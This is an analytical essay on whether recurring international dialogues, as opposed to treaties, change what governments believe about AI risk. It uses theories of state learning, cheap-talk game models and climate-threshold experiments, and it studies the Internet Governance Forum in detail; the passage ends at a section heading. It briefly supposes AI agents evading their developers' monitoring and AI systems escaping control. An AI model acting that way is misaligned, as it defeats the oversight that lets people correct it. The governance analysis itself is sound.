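# Can recurring international dialogues, rather than treaties, teach governments about AI risk?

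## Dialogues, treaties and what counts as learning by a government

Governments deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by talking about them. Ministers and officials have met at a series of AI summits since 2023, the United States and China have held separate talks, and in July 2026 the United Nations opened a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first meeting in Geneva. Earlier work took place mostly within single countries and regions, or in smaller groups such as the G7 and the OECD. Most of these meetings cannot oblige a government to do anything, although there are some binding agreements, such as a Council of Europe convention on AI that opened for signature in 2024.

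Whether recurring dialogues change what governments believe about AI risk, and what governments then do about it, matters in practice because a meeting is quick to arrange, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and more years to enter into force. Dialogues are well worth the effort if governments learn from them, but otherwise they take up time that could have gone into negotiating a firmer agreement. The AI forums are too new for their own record to answer the question, so most of the evidence has to come from older bodies in other fields.

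A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong, even where courts have little power to enforce it. Soft law is a loose term for texts that states adopt without meaning to bind themselves, such as declarations, codes of conduct and most resolutions of the UN General Assembly. A dialogue process is a recurring meeting or review among governments, often with companies, scientists or campaigners present, whose conclusions create no legal obligation. It may produce soft law, as when a summit ends in a declaration, or only a record of what people said. The participants may also discuss binding rules.

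Three older processes serve for comparison, and they stand at different distances from binding law.

- **The Internet Governance Forum.** Since 2006 the United Nations has convened this yearly meeting, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups discuss internet policy. It has no treaty behind it and negotiates no agreements.
- **The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).** Scientists assess the published evidence on climate change for the panel, and governments approve the summaries. The panel prescribes no policy, but its reports serve the UN climate convention, which is a treaty.
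- **The health reviews.** After major outbreaks the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes outside experts to judge how the International Health Regulations worked, and it also organizes visits by foreign evaluators who score a country's readiness. The regulations bind 196 states, while the reviewers' recommendations bind none.

If governments learned only from dialogues closely linked to a treaty, that would be a reason to think the treaty caused the learning.

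### What it means for a state to learn

In the last years of the Cold War, many foreign policy scholars used the idea of learning, borrowed from psychology and organization theory, to explain why Washington and Moscow had changed their policies on nuclear weapons. They disagreed about what the word meant. The psychologist Philip Tetlock counted five usages, some of them incompatible. Learning could mean that a state responded to the pressures of the international system, changed the content of its beliefs, came to think in a more complex way, changed its organizations and political culture, or matched its means to its ends more efficiently.

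*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) distinguishes simple from complex learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to choose a better way to pursue a goal it already had. In complex learning, it recognizes that its goals conflict, or that causes and effects are more complicated than it had thought, and reorders its priorities. An example in one of the paper's footnotes seems to be a clear case of simple learning. The US Air Force decided that keeping rail-mobile missiles in garrison might be safe enough after it saw the Soviet Union do the same with its new SS-24. A general staff that stopped believing anyone could win a nuclear war would have to reorder its priorities, because it would have to start caring whether its opponent felt secure enough not to strike first.

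Nye looked at five areas of the nuclear relationship, including the spread of weapons to other countries and the stability of the arms race, and found that the degree of learning varied among them. It is therefore usually too broad to ask whether a government has learned. A government could learn a lot about AI and cyberattacks but nothing about losing control of AI systems.

The political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished learning from a lesser kind of change, which he called adaptation. In *When Knowledge Is Power* (1990), he argued that international organizations change most effectively when they can redefine the causes of the problem they face, but that change usually starts as adaptation, with little systematic questioning of past behavior. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, explains that an actor is still adapting when it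 tries new measures because the old ones are failing, or even when it changes its goals, as long as it never questions its beliefs about cause and effect.

By that standard learning is rare. Haas and Haas (1995), in *Learning to Learn*, examined thirteen international organizations that came under pressure to take the environment seriously after 1987. Ten of them introduced procedures for assessing environmental impact, but Haas and Haas judged that only two, the UN Environment Programme and the World Bank, had fully learned to work environmental concerns into their main business. This suggests that counting new procedures can overstate learning. One weakness of the study is that it relied on inferring beliefs from programs rather than observing them directly, because Haas and Haas defined learning partly by behavior that shows a new understanding and worked largely from what the organizations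 did and published.

In *Learning and foreign policy*, Levy (1994) wrote that people learn when observing and interpreting experience changes their beliefs, or their confidence in those beliefs, or gives them new beliefs, skills or procedures. Levy distinguished causal learning, about which actions lead to which results, from diagnostic learning, about the situation and what other actors want and can do. A minister who concludes that testing AI models before release prevents accidents has done the first kind of learning, and one who concludes that a rival government is also worried about accidents has done the second. A meeting may be rather better for the second kind than the first.

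Levy's definition of learning does not require the lesson to be correct. Truman in Korea, Eden at Suez, Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis and Johnson in Vietnam all invoked the "lessons of Munich", and Levy observes that such inferences often influence policy far more than the usual rules of evidence would justify. A forum that convinced governments of a comforting falsehood about AI would therefore still count as having taught them.

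From here on, state learning means a lasting change in what a government's decision-makers believe, caused by new evidence or argument. This definition follows Levy more than Haas. Tactical adjustment means a change in what a government says or does in response to pressure or incentives, without a change in its beliefs. If a ministry adopts a safety test because new data persuaded it that the test works, it has learned a small thing, of the kind Nye called simple. If it adopts the test because an ally insisted, it has only adjusted. Tactical adjustment is narrower than Haas's adaptation, which could include both cases.

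A hypothetical case shows why a government's behavior is a poor guide to whether it has learned. Two governments attend the same forum and hear the same evidence that AI agents can evade their developers' monitoring. The first passes a testing law within a year because its largest trading partner has made testing a condition of market access. Its officials still think the danger is fanciful and would repeal the law if the partner dropped that condition. In the second, the responsible officials raise their estimate of the chance of a serious incident within five years from 5 to 30 percent, but no law passes because the finance ministry will not pay for a regulator and an election is close. Someone who looked only at their laws would wrongly conclude that the first government had learned and the second had not. A third government that already required testing might change nothing but become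 more confident that it had been right, which also counts as learning under Levy's definition.

A government learns when the people whose views decide its policy change their minds, and a delegate persuaded at a dialogue may not be one of them. Nye's notes cite two Soviet officers who disagreed about nuclear war. General Talenskii wrote in 1965 that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea of thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance was harmful and led to "moral disarmament".

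### Four questions for every case

Bar-Siman-Tov, extending a scheme of Levy's, describes the route from experience to policy as a chain. Experience changes leaders' beliefs; the new beliefs lead them to consider a new policy; they have to want it enough to get past the obstacles; and institutions have to gather political support for it. The chain can break at any link, which is why a single verdict on whether a forum "worked" is seldom much use. Four questions can go to every case instead:

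1. Did beliefs change?
2. Did the dialogue cause the change?
3. Did policy or practice follow?
4. Did the change last?

The natural evidence that a dialogue changed a government's thinking is a record of what the government thought before and after, such as opening statements, cabinet papers, internal risk assessments and testimony to parliament. Public statements are the weakest of these, since officials write them for an audience and a minister who wants to please the hosts will sound persuaded. An assessment that a ministry wrote for its own use is much stronger evidence. Interviews can fill the gaps, and Nye drew on conversations with Soviet academicians and officials in Washington. But people who have given years to a forum tend to think it was worthwhile, and some of them depend on it for their funding. Their high ratings therefore show little more than that they valued the forum. A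 delegate who admits to having arrived with a mistaken view, and can explain what changed it, is a better witness.

The second question, attribution, is the hardest. It requires showing that a change would not have happened, or not so soon, without the dialogue. Researchers cannot observe the same government both attending and not attending a meeting, so they need indirect evidence. They can look for an argument that appears first in a forum's report and then, in much the same words, in a ministry's memorandum. They can also compare states that took part with states that did not.

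Comparing members of a forum with non-members often misleads, because states already keen to act are more likely to join. In a hypothetical case, 60 states join a forum on AI incidents and 40 do not. Three years later, 30 of the members and 8 of the outsiders have a law on reporting incidents, or 50 percent against 20. But 24 of those 30 members and 4 of those 8 outsiders already had a bill in parliament when the forum first met. Among the states that began without a bill, 6 of 36 members and 4 of 36 outsiders passed a law, or 17 percent against 11. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to about 6, which could be chance with so few states. The forum may still have helped the existing bills pass, and the documents might show this even though the comparison cannot.

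Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, proposed that states tend to draw lessons only from high-impact events such as large wars and economic depressions, and tested the theory on the alliances that small powers chose in the twentieth century. If Reiter is right, governments are readiest to learn after a crisis, which is also when it is hardest to tell what taught them. The WHO convenes its reviews because an outbreak has happened, so any reform that follows a review also follows an outbreak. Bar-Siman-Tov faces the same difficulty with the Arab–Israeli conflict. Four wars between 1948 and 1970 failed to produce the kind of learning that calms a conflict, but the 1973 war did produce it. The difference may be due to the scale of the losses, leaders' greater sensitivity to losses, the indecisive result, or Henry Kissinger's energetic mediation, and one case is not enough to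 separate these explanations. To separate a review's influence from the crisis's, it helps to ask whether governments adopted the specific remedies the review proposed or only general ones that any alarmed government would have adopted.

For the third question, a law that cites a report is good evidence that the report reached the people who drafted the law, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Haas and Haas note that many developing countries based legislation on the WHO's recommended exposure limits for chemicals, and they regard this as more often imitation than reflection. The limits may still protect people, so imitation is worth recording separately from learning.

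Researchers also need to check practice separately from policy. When American campaigners and the US government pressed the World Bank over projects that were destroying Amazon rainforest, the Bank first set up an environmental department that had no influence over its lending. It later placed environmental staff in each of its operational divisions, and by 1994 it had added nearly two hundred specialists. A researcher who looked only at the new department would have recorded a reform and missed that lending had hardly changed. The episode also suggests that learning can follow tactical adjustment, since the Bank began by responding to pressure and, according to Haas and Haas, later came to see its work differently.

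Whether a change lasts depends largely on who leaves. Elections and staff rotation remove the people who learned, and the lesson goes with them unless the agencies that make policy have adopted it and a governing coalition has committed to it. Turnover can also be mistaken for learning, because a new government may hold quite different beliefs from the last one although no individual in either has changed their mind. Haas and Haas guessed that an international order built on shared expert knowledge might stay stable for perhaps a decade. Evidence about AI may go out of date sooner, and a government that held the same view of the technology for ten years would probably have stopped learning. In this field, a change counts as lasting if it survives a change of minister and is revised only in response to better evidence.

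## When talk without obligations can change a government's choice

Talk may change a government's choice in three ways, even if the government has promised nothing and remains free to do what it had planned. The government may get information it lacked, come to accept an argument, or start to worry about what other governments and its own voters will think of it. Each way works only under certain conditions, and knowing them makes it easier to judge whether a dialogue caused a change or merely came before it.

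### What a costless message can convey

Suppose one government has tested a powerful AI system built in its country, and a second government must decide how strictly to restrict the system in its own market. The first government knows how dangerous the system is and can say whatever it likes without penalty, while the second cannot check what it is told. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an informed sender can tell a listener who understands the sender's motives.

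Whether such talk can change the listener's choice depends on how far apart the sender's and listener's interests are. Suppose the danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. The listener wants restrictions that match the danger, so it would answer a danger of 0.6 with restrictions of 0.6. The sender wants them lower by a fixed amount b, perhaps because restrictions hurt its exporters. If b is 0.05, it would prefer restrictions of 0.55 for the same danger. Each party's loss grows with the square of the gap between the restrictions chosen and those it prefers.

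Honest reporting of exact figures cannot last here. If the listener took every figure at face value, a sender that had measured 0.6 would report 0.55 and get the response it wanted. The listener would anticipate this and add 0.05 to every figure, and the sender would then understate the danger by more. Honest reporting can last if the sender gives only the range that the danger falls in. The sender could then lie only by naming a different range, which would usually move the listener's response further than the sender wants.

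Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a graduate course at MIT, derives the condition that fixes the bands. At each boundary the sender must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, and on the assumptions above this makes neighboring bands differ in length by 4b. With N bands, these differences add up to 2N(N−1)b, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1. The number of distinguishable messages is therefore at most the largest whole number N for which

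2N(N−1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. For a sender that understates risk, the messages divide the scale at about 0.53 and 0.87. "Low" covers 0 to 0.53, "medium" covers 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" covers 0.87 to 1. The listener answers each message with the middle of its band, which is 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. A sender at the first boundary would like restrictions of 0.48, which is equally far from 0.27 and 0.70, so it gains nothing by switching between "low" and "medium".

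The bands are widest at the reassuring end. When a government known for playing down risk calls a system fairly safe, it tells the others little, because it would use the same words for half the scale. But they can take an admission of grave danger almost literally. Three messages still remove about 81 percent of the listener's uncertainty, measured as the average squared error. At b = 0.1 only two messages are possible, and they remove 63 percent. At b = 0.2 there are still two, but they remove just 27 percent. From b = 0.25 upward, talk conveys no information, even though both governments still agree that a very dangerous system needs much tighter restrictions than a safe one.

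These figures describe the best case. Wolitzky points out that there is always another stable outcome, in which the sender says nothing of substance and the listener ignores the message. If everyone at a forum expects empty phrases, no delegation gains much by being specific, so the forum can get stuck in generalities even when its members' interests are close. In the case above, both sides would be better off with the more informative outcome, which is a reason to establish a habit of specific reporting early.

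Listeners may believe a comparison even when they would not believe an absolute claim. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe a seller who says both are excellent. But the seller, who only wants a sale, has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a government that would never call its own AI systems unsafe might say truthfully which of two risks worries it more. However, the seller must not care which good sells, and Wolitzky doubts that results of this kind would hold if the seller had even slight preferences.

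Evidence that others can check makes a much larger difference. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, silence is informative. Governments whose systems tested as safest publish their results. Listeners then assume that a silent government has worse results, so the governments with the next-best results gain by publishing too, and so on until only those with the worst results have no reason to publish.

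A government's silence about its test results suggests that they are bad only if listeners know the results exist. Otherwise, the government may not have run the tests. An agreement to run a common set of tests could therefore matter as much as an agreement to publish the results. Listeners also need a way to check what they are told, such as test logs or enough access to the system to repeat the test.

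### When a changed belief is enough

Even a message that everyone believes may not change policy. Suppose a state is about to allow the release of an untested AI system. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system has a flaw that would cause a disaster, with a loss of 100 units, and it expects to gain 20 units by releasing first. The expected loss is 10 units, so it goes ahead.

The state's officials then attend a meeting where they see a report of a warning sign that is four times as likely to appear if the flaw is real as if it is not. The odds of a flaw were 1 to 9 and are now 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31 percent. If the state would bear the whole loss itself, this change in belief is enough to make it hold back, because the expected loss is now 31 and the gain is 20.

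If half the loss would fall on other countries, the state compares its own expected loss of 15 with its gain of 20 and still goes ahead with the release, although the expected loss to the whole world exceeds that gain. The state has learned as much in this case as in the other.

Better evidence could still change a state's choice. A state that bears half the loss would hold back once it thought a flaw more than 40 percent likely, which would take a report more than six times as likely to appear if the flaw is real than if it isn't. But a state that bears less than a fifth of the loss would release even if it were certain of disaster, because its share of the loss would be smaller than its gain of 20. Only a change in the payoffs would help then. In the 15-against-20 case, trading partners could agree to withdraw trade worth 5 from any state that released an untested system, and that would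 be enough. Rivals could also reduce the gain by promising to wait, since part of it comes from being first, but the state would have to believe them. Trade penalties have drawbacks too. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, rich countries with strong institutions were the most likely to see trade measures on climate as legitimate and useful, while others saw them as more of a risk to cooperation.

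### Disasters with a known or an unknown threshold

Parties can keep promises that nobody enforces if each would lose by breaking its own. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested when this happens with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played for cash in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 and put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold of 150 chips, each member lost €15. The cheap chips came to only 100 per group, so the group could reach the threshold only by buying expensive ones as well. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

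In half of the 40 groups, the players knew the threshold. In the other half, they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a computerized wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the disaster, while none of the other 20 did. Sixteen of those 20 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent risk.

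All the groups could communicate in the same way, but they differed in how well they kept their promises. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged. When it was unknown, players pledged slightly more on average, nearly 16 chips compared with about 14.5, but contributed only about 8. Players said afterward that they had seen their proposals as a way to get others to contribute.

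The difference comes from the players' incentives. If the threshold is 150 chips and nine players give 15 each, the tenth saves €5 by leaving out the expensive chips but loses €15 in the disaster, so keeping the promise is in that player's own interest. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the player who buys it, with €0.15 coming from a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of disaster and €0.05 from the return on the chip.

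Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then compared five degrees of uncertainty, with 100 students in each. With these payoffs, self-interest should support cooperation if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips.

| Where the threshold could lie | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
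|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second row and the third, where the theory predicted it would. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 gave the players much better information but did not save any group. A scientific panel could likewise greatly reduce governments' uncertainty without changing what they do, until a last small reduction has a large effect.

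But the students played only once and had the same information throughout, while governments meet repeatedly and the evidence changes between meetings. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) came closer to those conditions. In its experiment, 240 people in Australia played in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew that they needed $120 in total. The others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

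The average probability of avoiding disaster was 90 percent when the threshold was known and 42 percent when it was uncertain. It was 38 percent with a warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156, and 61 percent with one that narrowed it to $108–$132. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 61 and 42 percent could be due to chance, but the more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Even then, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although this was just $22 per person.

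Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would escape its developers' control, or whether there is one such level. The experiments suggest that while the uncertainty is this wide, fear of the danger will not be enough to keep governments to their pledges. In the 2012 experiment, all ten groups that knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss avoided the disaster. Once governments agree that a catastrophe would be very bad, further work on how bad it would be may therefore do less for cooperation than work on what would trigger it. Students risking a few euros are a weak guide to how governments would act, and the limit of 15.8 chips depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose, so the direction of these results is more useful than the numbers.

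### Persuasion by experts and by argument

So far each government has known what it wants and lacked only facts. Persuasion can also change what a government thinks its interests are. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal International Organization, Peter Haas (1992) argued that networks of experts often cause this change. He called such a network an epistemic community. Its members have recognized expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and policy aims.

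The process starts when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis, and turn to specialists, who explain what causes what and who stands to win or lose. This may lead a government to find interests it did not know it had. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which keeps their views influential after the crisis. Officials who have adopted the ideas carry them to other governments. Meetings and conferences help the ideas spread, though Haas did not think the members of a community had to meet formally.

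Shared beliefs about causes distinguish such a community from a lobby. Haas expected its members to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined those beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales formed such a community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not.

Nuclear arms control is the clearest precedent for a danger that has not yet happened. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits a community of American experts with a key role in creating the shared international understanding behind it. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, so the experts had to rely on theory. Adler describes several factions among them that had enough in common to stand together against their rivals, which suggests that governments could learn from AI researchers before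 the researchers settle all their disputes. But Washington and Moscow also had strong cost and security reasons to limit their weapons, so it is hard to say how much the experts' ideas added.

Haas acknowledged that expert communities have limits. Leaders may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps, the decision tends to be political. Even a united community has influence only within the bounds that powerful states allow. In the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only on questions outside the main political disputes. An expert community can also reach a consensus that is wrong.

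The evidence for the theory is also more limited than its fame suggests. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the later research dealt only with scientists and with single cases. Single-case studies can show how experts persuaded a government, but not how often experts try and fail.

Diplomats may also persuade one another directly. In *Let's Argue!*, Risse (2000) proposed that besides pursuing fixed interests and following norms, states also argue about whether a claim is true or a demand is justified. One objection is that diplomats act on instructions and give reasons because reasons sound better than demands. A delegate who seems persuaded may be carrying out a plan made at home.

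Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, accept much of this. They studied a set of negotiations and found that arguing and bargaining nearly always went together, and that it was impossible to establish whether negotiators were seeking the truth. They argue that this matters little, because a delegation that only repeats its position may keep its power to block but will have little influence on the result. Even a cynical delegation therefore has to answer objections and appear open to a better case. Both sides then have to appeal to an outside authority, such as an earlier treaty, scientific evidence or an audience, which may favor the weaker party. In several of their cases, more powerful actors moved toward the arguments of less powerful ones. Risse calls this process argumentative entrapment.

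The reply shows that arguments can change positions, but a trapped delegation may give way without being persuaded. By the definition used here, that is tactical adjustment, not state learning. *The false promise of the better argument* argues that nobody can observe genuine persuasion, so scholars who claim to find it are relying on their own view of which argument was better. This seems too pessimistic, since private records can show officials changing their minds. Ulbert and colleagues suggest comparing the reasons governments give for accepting a result. Persuasion is more likely if the reasons are the same, but if each government gives a different one, they have probably struck a compromise. One could apply this test to an AI summit by comparing how ministers explain the declaration to their own parliaments.

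Entrapment may be weaker in a dialogue than in the negotiations that Ulbert and colleagues studied. A delegation that keeps repeating itself in a negotiation loses influence over a text it may have to accept, but it loses very little by doing so at a meeting with no text to agree on.

### Pressure without penalties

Governments also respond to approval and embarrassment. In *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished persuasion, in which people change their minds, from social influence, in which they go along with a group to gain standing or avoid disapproval. Johnston largely studied China's part in security institutions such as the ASEAN Regional Forum, which has almost no means of rewarding or punishing its members. A Chinese official who came to believe in such a forum and defended it in Beijing would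 have been persuaded. If China accepted a rule only to avoid being alone in refusing it, that would be social influence, a form of tactical adjustment.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, measured the effect of disapproval with no other enforcement behind it. They adapted their chip game for 195 students in groups of five. Disaster was certain if a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and the risk then fell steadily to zero at 100. In three of the four versions, players graded one another on the German school scale from 1 to 6, and everyone saw the average grades. The grades did not affect anyone's payment. Depending on the version, players gave them after the pledges, between two rounds of contributions, or at the end.

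Grading led players to set higher targets and make higher pledges, but it had much less effect on what they paid. The best result came from grading at the end, with contributions 19 percent higher than without any review and an average risk of disaster of 62 percent instead of 84 percent. Even that difference was only borderline statistically significant. These players saw their grades too late to change anything, so any effect must have come from knowing they would be graded. A forum might achieve more by announcing in advance that it will compare each government's record with its promises than by commenting on the promises when governments make them.

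The students knew each other only by letters and had nobody else to answer to, whereas a minister answers to voters. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz ran survey experiments on national samples in the United States about the Paris climate agreement. Foreign criticism increased public support for keeping the commitment, and the effect was larger when the country had partly complied. This kind of pressure depends on the public hearing the criticism and being able to punish the government for ignoring it. Closed-door talks lose most of this pressure, although they may produce more candid information.

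## Open discussion without negotiated outcomes: the Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum grew out of a dispute that governments could not settle. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, delegations disagreed over whether an intergovernmental body should run the internet or the private sector should stay in the lead. Nitin Desai, who chaired a working group on the question between the two meetings, recalled in Digital Watch's *IGF Retrospective* that developing countries felt they had little influence over a system controlled mainly by the United States and ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that coordinates internet names and addresses. The summit did not change who controlled the system, but it asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum for discussion.

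Two paragraphs of the summit's final document, the Tunis Agenda, define what the forum may do. Paragraph 72, which the Internet Governance Forum reproduces in its description of itself, lists twelve tasks, including discussing public policy, helping separate international bodies talk to one another, spreading good practice and advising on cheaper internet access in developing countries. The forum should also identify emerging issues and may make recommendations on them "where appropriate". Under paragraph 77, as summarized by the online outlet BTW Media, the forum oversees nobody, replaces no existing body, makes no binding decisions and stays out of the internet's technical and daily operation.

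The forum's main event is a yearly meeting that lasts about a week and is free to attend. According to DiploFoundation's *Internet Governance Forum*, an early study of the forum's impact, 1,350 delegates from 97 countries came to the first one in Athens in 2006. The 2023 meeting in Kyoto had 9,279 participants from 178 countries, about a third of them online. A 40-person advisory group plans the program. Its members come from governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic communities, and the Secretary-General appoints them and replaces a third of them each year. Participants propose the workshops, and the group chooses among them. The host government pays for the meeting, and voluntary donations pay for a small secretariat in Geneva.

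The forum's work continues between meetings. In February 2026 it had 32 "dynamic coalitions", groups that anyone can join to work on one subject for several years. Best practice forums collect experience on a topic that the advisory group picks, and policy networks write reports on subjects such as AI. More than 178 national, regional and youth forums follow the same principles but run themselves.

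None of these bodies negotiates a text. The chair of each yearly meeting writes a summary, and since 2017 the forum has also published short "messages" with the main points. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026), which came out of a webinar held by the advisory group's strategy working group, describes the messages as extracts selected overnight from what workshop organizers send in. It calls this inadequate for a document meant to influence other institutions.

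The forum's lack of power made it easier to join. BTW Media points out that governments could attend without giving up sovereignty, companies could explain their operations without accepting a global regulator, and technical bodies could discuss the public effects of their work without submitting it to a vote. It also made people more willing to talk. *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), the main study of the forum's impact, quotes a participant from the technical community who said people speak freely "because we're not trying to negotiate a document". Another participant, from a company, reported learning more about Mexican policy from 15 minutes on the stairs with a Mexican senator than from other sources.

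Negotiations over binding rules on related questions went badly over the same period. When governments met in 2012 to revise the international telecommunication regulations, the United States and 55 other countries walked out or refused to sign. This is only weak evidence for the forum's method, because the forum never asked anyone to accept a rule. Officials can speak freely at the forum because its meetings don't produce binding decisions, but for the same reason they can ignore what they hear there.

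### The main impact study

The UK government's technology department commissioned *Net Effects* to inform a planned 2025 UN review of the forum. The DNS Research Federation, a British nonprofit, did the research between October 2023 and February 2024. Its researchers interviewed 48 people, 58 percent of them from developing regions, and used AI tools to search more than 1,500 forum documents for themes.

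The study's stated purpose was to document the forum's positive impact, so the researchers interviewed people who had been to at least two meetings or had spent years in leading roles in internet governance. They did not hear from officials who came once and saw no reason to return. The interviewees' support for renewing the forum's mandate averaged 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the seven authors, Chris Buckridge, was also a co-chair of the advisory group's strategy working group, according to Cassa and Esterhuysen. The findings may still be correct, but for these reasons the study's specific, checkable details deserve more weight than its overall verdict.

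The document search shows what people discussed and when. Only two sessions mentioned disinformation in 2016, but the subject entered the top ten the next year and came up in 34 sessions in 2023. The forum evidently picks up new subjects quickly. But a count of sessions can't show that anyone changed their mind, and it can make coincidence look like influence. Caeiro and colleagues link the forum's debates on net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic alike, to India's 2016 ban on Free Basics, a Facebook program that offered free access to selected sites. The workshop they give as an example took place in 2018, two years after the ban.

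Their account of a Brazilian bill on disinformation is more convincing. Several Brazilian legislators attended the 2019 meeting in Berlin, where they heard about the European Union's plans for what became the Digital Services Act. One of them wrote the bill about a year later, and the legislators invited Brazilian experts they had met in Berlin to the first drafting meetings. But this account comes from one of those experts, and the legislators may have gone to Berlin because they already meant to regulate.

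### Exchange points in Africa

An internet exchange point is a place where local networks pass traffic directly to each other. Without one, an email between two people in the same city may travel through another continent, and their providers pay for the detour. The equipment need not cost much; at a Pacific regional forum in 2017, the region's address registry suggested that $1,000 was enough to set one up. It is harder to find skilled people, persuade competitors to trust each other and get the regulator's permission.

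One interviewee remembered barely 12 working exchange points in Africa in 2007. Caeiro and colleagues count 19 in 2010, 46 in 2020 and 53 across 36 countries in 2023. They trace the forum's contribution through three levels. Panels at the global meetings between 2007 and 2012 explained why exchange points mattered and what obstacles they faced. From 2012 the regional forums focused on funding, and one regional organizer applied for a grant through the process and received it. National forums then brought competing operators together with regulators. Some countries changed their policies, some passed laws that opened the market to more operators, and some only clarified whether an exchange point needed a license.

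This probably involved real learning, of the kind Nye called simple. The regulators already wanted cheaper internet access and learned a better way to get it. The operators stood to save money, so they had little reason to mislead each other. Practice clearly changed, and the change has lasted. The evidence is weak on the first two of the four questions, because the study does not record what any regulator believed beforehand or compare countries that had an active national forum with countries that had none.

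There are several rival explanations. The government of Luxembourg and a European Union trust fund paid for exchange points, and the African Union had its own program to build them. Demand was also growing as more Africans came online. Caeiro and colleagues attribute the funding to the forum's results, but the donors may have had other reasons.

According to the study's figures, Africa gained just over two exchange points a year between 2007 and 2010, just under three a year over the next decade, and just over two a year after that. Growth did not obviously accelerate after the regional forums took up funding in 2012, although we could easily miss an acceleration with only four data points, one of them from memory. The forum probably helped some countries build exchange points sooner, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the increase.

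### Licenses for community networks

A community network is a local network that residents own and run, usually in places too poor or remote to interest a commercial provider. These networks often need access to radio spectrum and permission to operate, but telecommunications law in many countries provided for neither.

Community networks came up at the forum as early as 2008. After discussions at the 2015 meeting, participants formed a dynamic coalition on the subject, which brought local projects together with regulators and donors. Caeiro and colleagues report that Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico have since introduced operator licenses for community networks. They also report that Kenya has committed money to about 100 of these networks from its universal service fund, which pays for access in underserved areas.

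Brazil provides the best evidence of influence. When its telecommunications regulator recognized community networks in 2020, its announcement cited a manual that the coalition had published as an official output of the forum, so the regulator's staff had seen the forum's work and thought it worth relying on. Argentina's regulator spoke about spectrum for rural areas at the 2018 meeting, so it may have been teaching others as much as learning.

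Attribution is again uncertain for most of the other countries. *Net Effects* gives few dates for their rules, so it is hard to tell whether a rule came before or after the coalition's work. Canadian and Swedish development agencies funded the early work in 2016, and campaign groups such as the Association for Progressive Communications and Mexico's Rizomatica led it. They would presumably have lobbied regulators anyway. One interviewee from civil society said the forum gave them the visibility to attract donors and the space to explain a complicated idea. This suggests the forum sped up a campaign that already had capable people.

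The coalition may also be unusual. At the 2026 webinar that Cassa and Esterhuysen describe, Wout de Natris, a member of another dynamic coalition, said that few people know of the work done between meetings and that it rarely influences policy.

### The end of US stewardship of internet names

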